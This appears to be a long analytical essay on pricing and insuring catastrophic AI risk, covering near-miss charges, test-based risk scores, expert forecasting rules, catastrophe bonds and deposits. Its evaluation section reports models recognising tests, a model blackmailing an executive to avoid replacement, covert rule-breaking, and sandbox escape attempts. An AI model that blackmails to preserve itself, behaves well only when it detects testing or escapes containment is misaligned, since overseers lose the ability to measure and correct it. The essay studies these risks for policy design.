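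The overall effect depends on how quickly the returns to care diminish. Suppose the risk is inversely proportional to spending, so that *p(x)* = *k*/*x* for some constant *k*. A developer that bears a fraction *f* of the expected loss minimises *x* + *fLk*/*x* and spends √(*fLk*), so its spending is proportional to the square root of *f*. At one-eightieth of the full charge, it spends about a ninth of the right amount. With no charge, it bears only the losses of its staff and shareholders, estimated earlier at about 1/70,000 of the total, and spends about 1/265 of the right amount. The partial charge therefore multiplies its spending on care by about 30, but leaves the risk about nine times as high as it should be.

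Those figures assume that the people in charge respond to money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. But a charge, unlike a reserve, takes the money away from the company. A company charged $80 billion a year would have less to spend on competing with its rivals, whatever its chief executive believed about the stakes.

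### When another near-miss costs nothing

A developer stops responding to charges once they reach the most it can pay. Weil writes in Noema that a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does once the harm is enough to bankrupt it. The maximum premium in New York's retrospective rating plan has the same effect on an employer with heavy losses.

If the charge is $40 billion per near-miss and the developer can pay at most $100 billion a year, the third near-miss in a year costs it only $20 billion and the fourth costs nothing. A developer that has had three by June can run its riskiest experiments for the rest of the year without paying more.

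The developer plans its precautions before it knows whether it will reach the ceiling, so the ceiling weakens the incentive even in years when it isn't reached. If near-misses occur at random and average two a year, about a third of years will have three or more. Preventing a near-miss then saves the developer about $22 billion on average, instead of $40 billion. The earlier limit of 1.25 in a million is therefore too generous unless the insurer can spread charges from bad years over good ones.

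Raising the charge doesn't help. At $100 billion per near-miss, the first one exhausts the developer's means, and the developer's average saving from preventing one falls to about $14 billion. At $20 billion per near-miss, the average saving is about $19 billion, nearly as much as at $40 billion. An insurer that charges the theoretically correct amount without accounting for the limit on what the developer can pay could therefore give the developer a weaker incentive than an insurer that charges less.

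Charging for more events at a lower price each would be better. If the developer averages 20 smaller precursors a year and pays $4 billion for each, the expected total is still $80 billion before the ceiling applies, but the yearly bill varies much less. Preventing one smaller event saves the developer about $3.4 billion on average, or 84 per cent of its price, compared with 54 per cent for the two large events. This works only if the smaller events share a cause with the catastrophe.

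Above the ceiling, the insurer needs a penalty other than money. If the law forbids developers to train or run frontier models without cover, the insurer could threaten to withdraw it, as American Nuclear Insurers can. The developer would then still have something to lose after its third near-miss.

### Paying developers to remove the warning signs

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may do less to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can then work better than a bonus.

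An insurer can count near-misses but can't observe the risk of catastrophe directly. Suppose again that a developer averages two near-misses a year, pays $40 billion for each and has a yearly risk worth $80 billion. Better isolation would cost $25 billion a year and halve both the near-misses and the risk. It would save the developer $40 billion a year in charges, so the developer would buy it if there were no cheaper way to reduce near-misses. But the developer can also halve its near-misses at almost no cost by deleting the test tasks that provoke them, which leaves the risk unchanged. Once it has done this, isolation would save only $20 billion a year in charges, so the developer no longer buys it, even though isolation would still halve the risk.

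Weil replies that damages should depend heavily on elasticity. Under that rule, the charge for catastrophic risk is zero if deleting the tasks is the cheapest way to prevent a near-miss. The developer then gains nothing by deleting the tasks, but it also gains nothing from isolation, which the charge should encourage.

Re-estimating *N* for each developer works better. After the deletion, the danger is still valued at $80 billion but only one near-miss a year remains, so the charge for that near-miss rises to $80 billion. Deleting the tasks therefore saves the developer nothing, while isolation would still save it $40 billion. This works only if the insurer can tell, from something other than the number of near-misses, that the danger has not fallen.

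A developer could still avoid most of the charge by making near-misses very rare. If it suppressed all but one near-miss in ten years, the charge for that one would have to be $800 billion. A company that can pay only $100 billion would expect to pay less than $10 billion a year for an $80 billion risk. Weil's formula has the same gap, since a developer that eliminates every compensable harm never faces a lawsuit.

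Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning supports a small charge for near-misses when they are easy to suppress. The insurer could instead require isolation and monitoring as conditions of cover, and keep its large charges for events that a developer can prevent only by becoming safer.

### Trout's objections to Weil

Trout made four objections to Weil's proposal in 2024. They concern damages set by courts, and a public insurer working under a statute would avoid some of them.

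One objection is that the proposal is legally new. Trout argues that it might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Weil concedes much of this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and resist awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil also told AXRP that courts had not adopted a related reform proposed by the better-known scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who would use punitive damages to make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Most of this objection would not apply to a surcharge written into a statute, because it is not an award of punitive damages. Developers could still challenge the statute, but they would have had clear notice of what they might owe.

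Trout also doubts that there are enough smaller harms linked to the uninsurable risks. This objection applies to an insurer as well as a court, because it concerns the risks rather than the institution that charges for them. An insurer has somewhat more evidence than a court, since it can base its charge on events that injured nobody and on conditions it finds during an inspection, but it still can't charge for a catastrophe that has no precursors.

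Another worry is that courts' estimates would be improvised and erratic and would ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least has a real failure to examine. Weil thinks unbiased errors matter little, but the limit on what a developer can pay creates a bias. Suppose the right charge is $40 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $50 billion would pay $30 billion on average.

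A legislature could reduce the variation by fixing a formula. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which damages rise by a set rule with the number of dangerous features a system has from a checklist. Weil thinks the weights are arbitrary and many of the features are matters of degree, but would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate. An insurer could apply one method to every developer and correct it as evidence accumulated, which would make its charges more consistent than jury awards. They would not necessarily be more accurate, because the insurer would still have to choose a probability of catastrophe, and reasonable estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of thousands.

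Finally, Trout argues that damages for correlated harms would send developers an indirect and noisy signal, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety. A published price list would make the signal much clearer, since a developer could look up the charge for an escape from containment before deciding how much to spend on preventing one. Lawyers would be no less attractive, however, because developers would dispute whether an event belongs on the list instead of how much they owe. If the charge is $40 billion, a developer gains by spending $1 billion on a dispute that improves its chance of avoiding the charge by more than 2.5 percentage points.

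## Rating on evaluation results and risk forecasts

A developer can suppress its near-misses without becoming safer, and an insurer that counts only near-misses would reward it for doing so. To detect this, the insurer needs a second measure of risk, which could come from tests of the developer's models, experts' forecasts or the price investors want for bearing the risk. The insurer could base premiums on any of these before anything has gone wrong. American bank regulators have charged banks based on current signs of trouble for more than thirty years.

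### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails. A failed bank pays no more premiums, so the FDIC has to charge for the risk of failure in advance. But for nearly sixty years it charged every bank the same rate. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that replaced the flat rate after the bank failures of the 1980s. From 1993, the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups based on the capital each held to absorb losses and a confidential rating from government examiners.

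The groups predicted failure well. When the FDIC applied them to data from 1985 to 2000, 0.77 per cent of banks in the safest group failed within five years, compared with 28.84 per cent in the riskiest. Yet the riskiest banks, with 37 times the failure rate, paid only about a third more, at 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits instead of 23. The FDIC kept the difference small because it needed money to rebuild its fund, most banks were in the safest group, and it feared that a full charge would cause weak banks to fail. The fear of causing failures applies less to AI, because a developer that can no longer afford to train models usually becomes less dangerous, provided someone keeps its existing models secure.

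Once the fund reached 1.25 per cent of insured deposits, the law stopped the FDIC from charging premiums to banks that had plenty of capital and good ratings. From 1996 to 2006, about 95 per cent of banks paid nothing. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks, holding $262 billion of deposits, had never paid a premium. Congress ended the restriction in 2006, and the FDIC began charging every bank again in 2007.

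Legislators had tied the premium to the balance of the fund, which is sensible if the only aim is to pay for failures, but a full fund doesn't make a bank careful. A plan for AI developers could make the same mistake, since a few quiet years would fill any fund and bring demands to suspend premiums. Banking still faces pressure to lower premiums. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that the FDIC proposed new cuts in June 2026 after its fund passed the legal minimum. Established small banks now pay between 5 and 32 cents per $100 of their assessment base, before adjustments, and would pay between 3 and 30. The safest would save 40 per cent and the riskiest about 6 per cent, so this cut would at least widen the relative gap between them.

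So few banks failed in the years before 2006 that the FDIC based a healthy small bank's premium on the estimated chance that examiners would downgrade it within a year. After hundreds of banks failed in the financial crisis, the FDIC could go back to predicting failure itself. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016) reports that small banks' rates now come from a statistical model of failure within three years. An insurer of AI developers could also start with a model that predicts containment failures, but it would never have the hundreds of catastrophes needed to check how well those failures predict catastrophe.

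### Turning test results into a score

The closest equivalent to a bank examination is an evaluation, which tests how an AI model behaves in a controlled setting. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous when told to try. Propensity tests measure how often it does so unprompted, and safeguard tests measure how often the developer's controls fail to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary by Reti and Weil, proposes that an industry body or standards authority combine such results into a Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would work like a credit rating, and safer developers would pay less for cover. Reti and Weil give no formula for the index.

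A simple rating would multiply the evaluation results, because a model has to get past every barrier to do harm. The table shows scores for two imaginary developers on one danger, a model escaping its sandbox.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: escapes when told to try | 50% | 90% |
| Propensity: tries to escape during ordinary tasks | 1% | 1% |
| Safeguards: monitors miss the attempt | 10% | 50% |
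| Score (product) | 5 in 10,000 | 45 in 10,000 |

If the charge is proportional to the score, B pays nine times as much as A for the same amount of activity. Matching A's monitoring would cut B's charge by four-fifths, and B can calculate that saving before spending anything. Averaging the results, as American Nuclear Insurers does with its twelve areas of performance, would work less well for this danger, because a model with a strong tendency to escape but no ability to do so would get a middling score.

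Because the rows are multiplied together, a zero in any row makes the whole charge zero. Suppose a model never tries to escape in 100 tests. A true rate of 3 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so the insurer should not treat the rate as zero. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 30,000 tests with no escape attempt. Running that many may be feasible within days, whereas at the rate assumed earlier an average developer would have one serious incident every thirty years. Tests therefore avoid the shortage of data that gave a developer's own record so little credibility.

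Running more tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

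Some models also behave better when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive at a fictional company. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test. Those runs may have differed in other ways, but Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence of a causal effect. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking and reduced it from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. The training also made the model more likely to reason that it was in a test, and that reasoning by itself reduced the rule-breaking, so it was unclear how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory.

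An insurer could lose a great deal this way. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but detects 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate is 1 per cent. If its successor is just as dangerous but detects 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate drops to 0.25 per cent and the developer's charge falls by three-quarters. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they ended. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a developer could get the same effect by accident if it trains a model until it passes its tests.

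Tests can also exaggerate the danger, as OpenAI found when it repeated its July 2026 test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so an insurer that requires more tests of unrestricted models will need to set conditions for containing those models.

The insurer could correct for errors in either direction by comparing test results with logs of real use. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting round a minor restriction, are common enough to measure in both. If a developer's tests predict such misbehaviour in 1 task per 1,000 and the logs show it in 5 per 1,000, the insurer could multiply the developer's propensity scores by five. This correction assumes that models hide serious misbehaviour about as much as minor misbehaviour, which is doubtful for a model that is waiting for an opportunity. Outside evaluators would also need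 to see the logs.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Trout's 2024 programme would rely on forecasts instead. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay the government a fee for each training run. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would put a value on the harm from several disaster scenarios. Experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely a given kind of model was to cause each disaster. They would include the developers' own experts, whose estimates could show what their private knowledge implies about risk without revealing the details.

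The fee is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its loss. Suppose the experts give a training run a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a long failure of the power grid, which the agency values at $1 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic, which it values at $16 trillion. The fee is then $100 million plus $160 million, or $260 million. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, at the earlier valuation, would raise the fee by $80 billion, so almost all of it would depend on the probability that is hardest to check.

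Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If the fee depended only on that, it would have the same fault as the old nuclear indemnity fees, because a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for equally large models. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which would require the survey to include questions about named developers and their precautions.

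Rewarding experts for accurately forecasting a catastrophe is difficult because the catastrophe may prevent payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt and is paid for accuracy at the end of the quarter. The firm will pay only if it survives, so the adviser does best to answer zero, whatever the true risk.

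Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays experts straight away by comparing them with one another. Each expert picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. An expert who picks answer *j* receives:

score = log(*x*ⱼ/*y*ⱼ) + *α* × Σₖ *x*ₖ·log(*q*ₖ/*x*ₖ)

- *x*ₖ is the share of experts who picked answer *k*.
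- *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of all the experts' predictions of that share.
- *q*ₖ is this expert's own prediction of it.
- *α* is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

The first part, the information score, is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. According to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), its only purpose is to reward honest predictions, and the information score is the part of interest. People who hold an opinion tend to take it as a sign that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. If everyone else is honest, an expert's own true opinion is therefore the answer most likely to be more common than predicted.

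As an example, 100 experts say whether a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster is above or below 1 in 10,000. Forty say above, and each of them predicts that 40 per cent will say so. The other sixty say below, and predict that only 20 per cent will say above. With *α* at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Experts who say "above" | Experts who say "below" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
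| Geometric mean of predictions for this answer | 26.4% | 71.3% |
| Information score | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Prediction score, weighted by *α* | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.42 | −0.22 |

At $10,000 a point, those who say "above" each gain about $4,200 on top of a flat fee, and those who say "below" each lose about $2,200 from it. The minority does better here because more people shared its view than the group expected. The rule works only with a fixed set of answers, so an insurer would have to offer probability bands instead of asking for an exact figure.

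Experts can defeat the rule by agreeing on their answers beforehand. If all 100 say "below" but predict that only half will, the answer looks surprisingly common and everyone scores 0.35, or about $3,500, compared with an average of $300 for honest answers. They could make still more by predicting a smaller share. Inflated scores can also occur without collusion. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the rule to training language models, describes a group of responses that earned a generous score because they converged on one answer while the predictions stayed spread out.

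Setting *α* at 1 would make the scores add up to zero, so the group as a whole could not profit at the insurer's expense. Developers would still want everyone to say "below", because it lowers their fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and fill most of the panel with independent experts. Conspirators also have some reason to cheat each other, since any one of them could score higher by secretly predicting the true result.

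A developer has a reason to lie even when it acts alone. If the $260 million fee comes from the average of 100 estimates, one developer that answers zero cuts its own fee by about $2.6 million, hundreds of times what it stands to lose on its score. Trout suggests either making the payments much larger or leaving a developer's estimate out when calculating its own fee. The second is cheaper, but the developer could then raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the danger of their models. Using the median estimate instead of the average would limit how far any one dishonest estimate could move a fee up or down.

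The rule also assumes that experts don't already know what their colleagues think. Prelec recognised that the advantage it gives honest answers shrinks towards zero when everyone knows how common each opinion is. Trout would therefore bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But AI researchers regularly publish their forecasts, and large surveys of their opinions already exist, so a ban would probably come too late.

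After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms of this kind, Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in policy. Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum told people that honest answers would earn them more, without explaining the rule. This made answers more accurate, but an AI developer with $260 million at stake would have its own economists analyse the rule. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) on a related mechanism, people could see what each combination of answers paid. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers, and were less truthful than people on a flat fee. The task was simple and repeated many times, which made coordination unusually easy.

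Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. It splits forecasters into teams and rewards each team for matching another team's median. In a trial by Karger and colleagues (2021) with 1,284 people, those who had to match a panel of top forecasters were significantly more accurate than those paid a flat fee, and nearly as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. But the method discourages people from using what only they know. Lehmann illustrates this with a game that rewards players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because nobody else is likely to be more specific. An insurer that used this method for AI would lose the private knowledge it was asking developers for.

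Scoring forecasts against actual outcomes is better when those outcomes will be known in time. An insurer could ask experts to forecast next year's containment failures at each developer and charge them a penalty equal to the square of the error. An expert who believes the chance is 20 per cent expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20 per cent and about 0.18 for reporting 5 per cent. The insurer would then need the less reliable methods only to estimate the chance that a containment failure leads to a catastrophe, and it might give more weight on that question to forecasters who had predicted containment failures well.

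### Bond prices and loss scenarios

Reti and Weil would get the estimate from investors. A catastrophe bond is a loan that investors lose if a specified disaster happens. Insurers use these bonds mostly to pass on hurricane and earthquake risk. An AI developer would sell one through a separate company, which would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, partly based on its Catastrophic Risk Index. If the specified event occurred, their money would go towards compensation.

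AI Frontiers estimates that the coupon would be 10 to 14 per cent if investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so hard to judge. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil regard this as a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

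The multiple gives developers a stronger incentive than the expected loss alone. On a $100 million bond with a multiple of five, a developer whose index raises the expected loss from 2 to 3 per cent pays $18 million a year instead of $12 million. But if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the extra 1 per cent adds $10 billion a year to the public's expected loss, and the developer's extra $6 million is less than a thousandth of that. The bond would be more useful as a source of information for a public insurer, which could work out the probability investors assign to the disaster and apply it to the full loss.

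That calculation depends on how much investors dislike the risk. A 12 per cent coupon implies a yearly probability of 2.4 per cent if they want a multiple of four, and 1.7 per cent if they want six. The multiple could be high for AI bonds, because a serious AI disaster would probably hit technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors avoid risks they cannot model. No bond price would include the risk of extinction, because investors have no reason to care about a financial loss they would not live to bear.

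The loss is also uncertain, and the terrorism insurance programme offers a way to estimate it. Once a year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and most insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software at about the same time. At least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

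The exercise estimates the cost of a disaster but not its probability. It would therefore fit Trout's programme well, because insurers could estimate the losses that Trout asks an agency to set, while the experts supplied the probabilities. The Treasury sees only combined, anonymous results, which is enough here because the cost of a pandemic doesn't depend on whose model caused it. A bigger problem is that insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay under insurance policies, which leaves out most deaths and lost output in a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, but reply that many people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

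### Combining forecasts with the record

| | Speed | Main source of error | Who could distort it | Dangers without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | After an event | Luck, because events are few | Developers that hide or suppress events | None |
| Evaluations | Before release | Tests differ from use | Developers that train for the test, and models that recognise it | Those a test can provoke |
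| Expert forecasts | Yearly | Experts share the same blind spots | Developers, and experts who collude | Those experts can imagine |
| Bond prices | Daily, if the bonds trade | Investors' appetite for risk | Traders with a stake in a developer | Those investors expect to survive |

Luck evens out as a record grows, but a bias in tests or forecasts can last for years without anyone noticing. An insurer therefore has good reason to start from the forecast and let events correct it. The credibility formula can do this if the class average gives way to a forecast for each developer. If tests and experts predict *E* serious incidents over the rating window and *A* actually happen, the revised estimate is:

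*E* × (*A* + *k*)/(*E* + *k*)

Suppose the class average is 0.1 incidents and *k* is 0.25, as in the earlier example of an industry whose members differ widely. The table gives the charge as a multiple of the class average.

| Forecast for the developer | No incident | One incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 incidents | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 incidents | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 incidents | 1.4 | 6.8 |

A developer with a poor forecast now pays more than the average even with a clean record, so deleting the tasks that provoke near-misses no longer earns it a discount. If forecasts prove good at predicting which developers are riskier, luck will explain more of the remaining differences in their records and *k* should rise, which gives each incident less weight. An incident at a developer with excellent test results is also evidence against the tests, so the insurer could give that developer's scores less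 weight until it finds out what the tests missed.

Dangers that give no warning need a separate charge, which a clean record cannot reduce. The insurer has only forecasts to base this charge on, and they may not distinguish one developer from another. In a later article, Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the technology risk of a particular AI company, and expects them to fall back on crude measures such as the scale of its operations. Trout argues that such a charge can still discourage companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity, even if it does little to make them more careful. Insurers can also require particular precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. For a model that might be concealing its aims, the insurer could require independent monitoring and base the charge on the system's scale and capability, however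 well the model had behaved in tests.

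## Choosing what the record changes and when the developer pays

An insurer can use a rating based on a developer's events and forecasts to raise the premium, raise the retention that the developer pays on each loss, or offer worse terms on the government's backstop. The developer pays a higher premium every year it stays in business, while the other changes mostly cost it money only after a loss that somebody can collect.

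### Premium, retention and backstop terms

Suppose a containment failure adds $500 million a year to a developer's premium for three years. The developer owes that money even if its models never harm anyone, so the surcharge can discourage conduct that risks extinction. Once the insurer has imposed the surcharge, however, the developer pays the same amount whether or not it improves, so only the prospect of another surcharge gives it a reason to improve.

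A higher retention keeps rewarding care after the event. Suppose the insurer instead raises the retention from $1 billion to $6 billion, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that does at least $6 billion of damage and leaves the developer able to pay. The change costs the developer an average of $100 million a year, less any premium cut for the reduced cover. Better isolation would cost $40 million a year and halve the chance of the accident. It would have saved the developer an average of $10 million a year under the old retention, but saves $60 million under the new one. The developer therefore buys the isolation, even if the insurer cannot observe it.

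In the extinction case, the higher retention adds nothing, because the developer pays neither $1 billion nor $6 billion. If the isolation also halves the risk of extinction, the public gets that benefit as a by-product. But the developer might also be able to spend another $40 million checking whether its model conceals its aims, which would do nothing to prevent ordinary accidents. That precaution would save it nothing under either retention. A retention can reduce the risk of extinction only by encouraging the developer to prevent smaller losses with the same causes, and a near-miss that harms nobody doesn't trigger it.

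Reducing the government's share of each loss or lowering the backstop's limit adds no real penalty when the loss would already ruin the developer. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and the government pays 90 per cent of losses above $20 billion. After a bad record, the government cuts its share to 80 per cent. On a loss of $120 billion, the developer's part of the excess rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, a significant increase for a company of that size. On a loss of $16 trillion, its part rises from about $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, and either would ruin it. Lowering the limit is worse. If the government will pay at most $50 billion instead of $100 billion, a $16 trillion disaster costs the developer no more than before, and its victims receive $50 billion less.

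Conditions on a developer apply before any loss. The government could require a developer with a bad record to accept independent monitoring, keep its strongest models off the internet or stop training until an inspector has checked its repairs. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance with "adaptive eligibility criteria", which could change with a developer's record. Neither the nuclear indemnity nor the terrorism programme worked this way. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism programme, which charges essentially flat rates, made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other developed countries did.

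| A bad record changes | When it costs the developer | Effect on care against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Every year it stays in business | Direct, if the record reflects the danger |
| Retention | After a loss it can pay | Only through smaller losses with the same causes |
| Backstop limit or share | After a very large loss that does not ruin it | Only through such losses, which are rarer |
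| Backstop conditions | As soon as they apply | Direct, if they are the right precautions and someone enforces them |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a government can ask for something in return for promising in advance to cover losses. But a developer that expects the government to rescue it anyway has little reason to fear worse terms.

### What a later payment is worth

A premium surcharge normally arrives some time after the event, so its effect depends on how much the developer cares about later payments. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to a payment compared with the same payment a year earlier. A yearly surcharge *s* that lasts three years and starts one year after the event is then worth, at the time of the event:

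*s* × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³)

With *s* at $500 million and *δ* at 0.9, the surcharge is worth $450 million + $405 million + $364.5 million, or about $1.22 billion. With *δ* at 0.5, it is worth about $0.44 billion. Delaying the surcharge by another year multiplies each total by *δ*.

| *δ* | First payment after one year | First payment after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.22 billion | $1.10 billion |
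| 0.7 | $0.77 billion | $0.54 billion |
| 0.5 | $0.44 billion | $0.22 billion |

NCCI's workers' compensation plan, with its typical delay of about eighteen months, falls between the two columns.

Part of the reduction is ordinary discounting. A company that can earn 10 per cent a year on its money values a payment due next year at about 0.91 of one due now. The company may also be insolvent by then, and its owners would lose nothing more by owing the surcharge. It may have left the programme by moving abroad, selling its models or, if membership is voluntary, withdrawing. The legislature might also end the charge, as Congress did for most banks when the deposit insurance fund was full. If the yearly chances of insolvency and of escaping the charge in another way are 5 per cent each, *δ* falls to 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.82.

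A company's managers may look less far ahead than its owners. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers hold their positions for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold them responsible for preventing very rare accidents. Trout argues that insurers can help by including future costs in current premiums. A surcharge spread over three years only partly does this, because an executive who expects to leave in eighteen months will be there for only the first of the three payments.

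### When a developer expects the world to change

AI developers also have an unusual reason to discount the future. Many of their employees think that AI will soon transform the company's position or end the world. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

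A developer that had an incident in December 2026 would make its first surcharge payment at the end of 2027. If it accepted these forecasts, and thought that $500 million would no longer matter to it after such a change, it would multiply the first payment by between 0.35 and 0.65. If the yearly chance of such a change stayed the same afterwards, the whole surcharge would be worth between $0.26 billion and $0.67 billion, before allowing for interest or insolvency. If that chance were 40 per cent, multiplying the 0.60 chance of no change by the earlier factor of 0.82 would give a *δ* of about 0.49.

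This calculation treats great wealth and extinction alike, but they affect a surcharge differently. Extinction cancels the payment, whereas a developer that becomes enormously rich still has to pay, and its shareholders would presumably prefer to keep the $500 million. The developer discounts the payment only because money is worth more to it during the race, when spending on computing power could decide who wins. The insurer could partly correct for this by setting the surcharge as a percentage of revenue, so that it grows if the developer succeeds.

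The insurer could also raise the later payments to offset the discount. At a *δ* of 0.5, payments of $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion would together be worth $1.5 billion at the time of the event. But a developer that expected nothing unusual to happen soon would value the same payments at about $5.4 billion, and the insurer can't see which belief a developer holds. Beliefs also change quickly. Less than three months before the update, even its most bullish author gave only a 50 per cent chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. The insurer would be safer using a charge that works equally well whatever the developer believes about 2028.

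### Bringing the payment forward

The simplest such charge is an immediate payment. If the insurer bills $1.22 billion as soon as it confirms the event, a patient developer is no worse off than under the three-year surcharge. For a developer with a *δ* of 0.5, the bill is almost three times as heavy as the surcharge.

An insurer that bills the developer immediately has to rely on incomplete facts. Investigators were still publishing findings about the Hugging Face breach weeks afterwards, for example. The insurer could take a provisional payment and correct it each year, as New York's retrospective plan does, and pay interest on any refund. A sudden bill could also push a company short of cash closer to failure. Trout cites studies in which firms with low profits had less safe products or more workplace injuries, so the payment might weaken the precautions it is meant to encourage.

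Shortening the rating window reduces the total the developer pays unless the insurer raises the annual surcharge. A $500 million surcharge that lasts one year instead of three would have to rise to $1.5 billion to collect the same total. At a *δ* of 0.5, that single charge would be worth $0.75 billion, compared with $0.44 billion for the three annual charges. A short window also discards evidence. If a typical developer has one serious incident in thirty years, the insurer needs to count incidents for as long as they help predict the developer's risk. It can use a long window to estimate risk and still collect the charge for each event quickly.

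Deposits are a stronger measure because the insurer holds the money before anything happens. Suppose each developer deposits $1.5 billion, which the insurer invests in safe assets and returns with interest if the developer keeps a clean record. After a containment failure, the insurer keeps the deposit without having to find the developer's assets or wait for the next policy. A developer can't avoid this penalty by leaving the programme if the insurer holds the deposit for a further period afterwards.

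But a deposit alone does not solve the problem of impatience, because a developer that forfeits it loses only money it would have got back later. If the insurer would have returned the $1.5 billion in three yearly instalments starting a year after the event, losing it costs the developer as much as the original surcharge, or $0.44 billion at a *δ* of 0.5 (leaving interest aside). If the whole sum was due back after three years, losing it costs less than $0.2 billion.

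There are two ways to fix this:

- The insurer can return the deposit more often. If the developer would have got the $1.5 billion back after three months, losing it costs about $1.26 billion, even at a *δ* of 0.5. But the insurer may return the money before it learns of an event. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to open a security incident after an agent first used the improvised message board.
- The law can require the developer to replace a lost deposit before it trains or runs another frontier model. The event then costs it $1.5 billion in cash at once, whatever it expects to happen later. This works only if the government is willing to stop a developer that does not pay.

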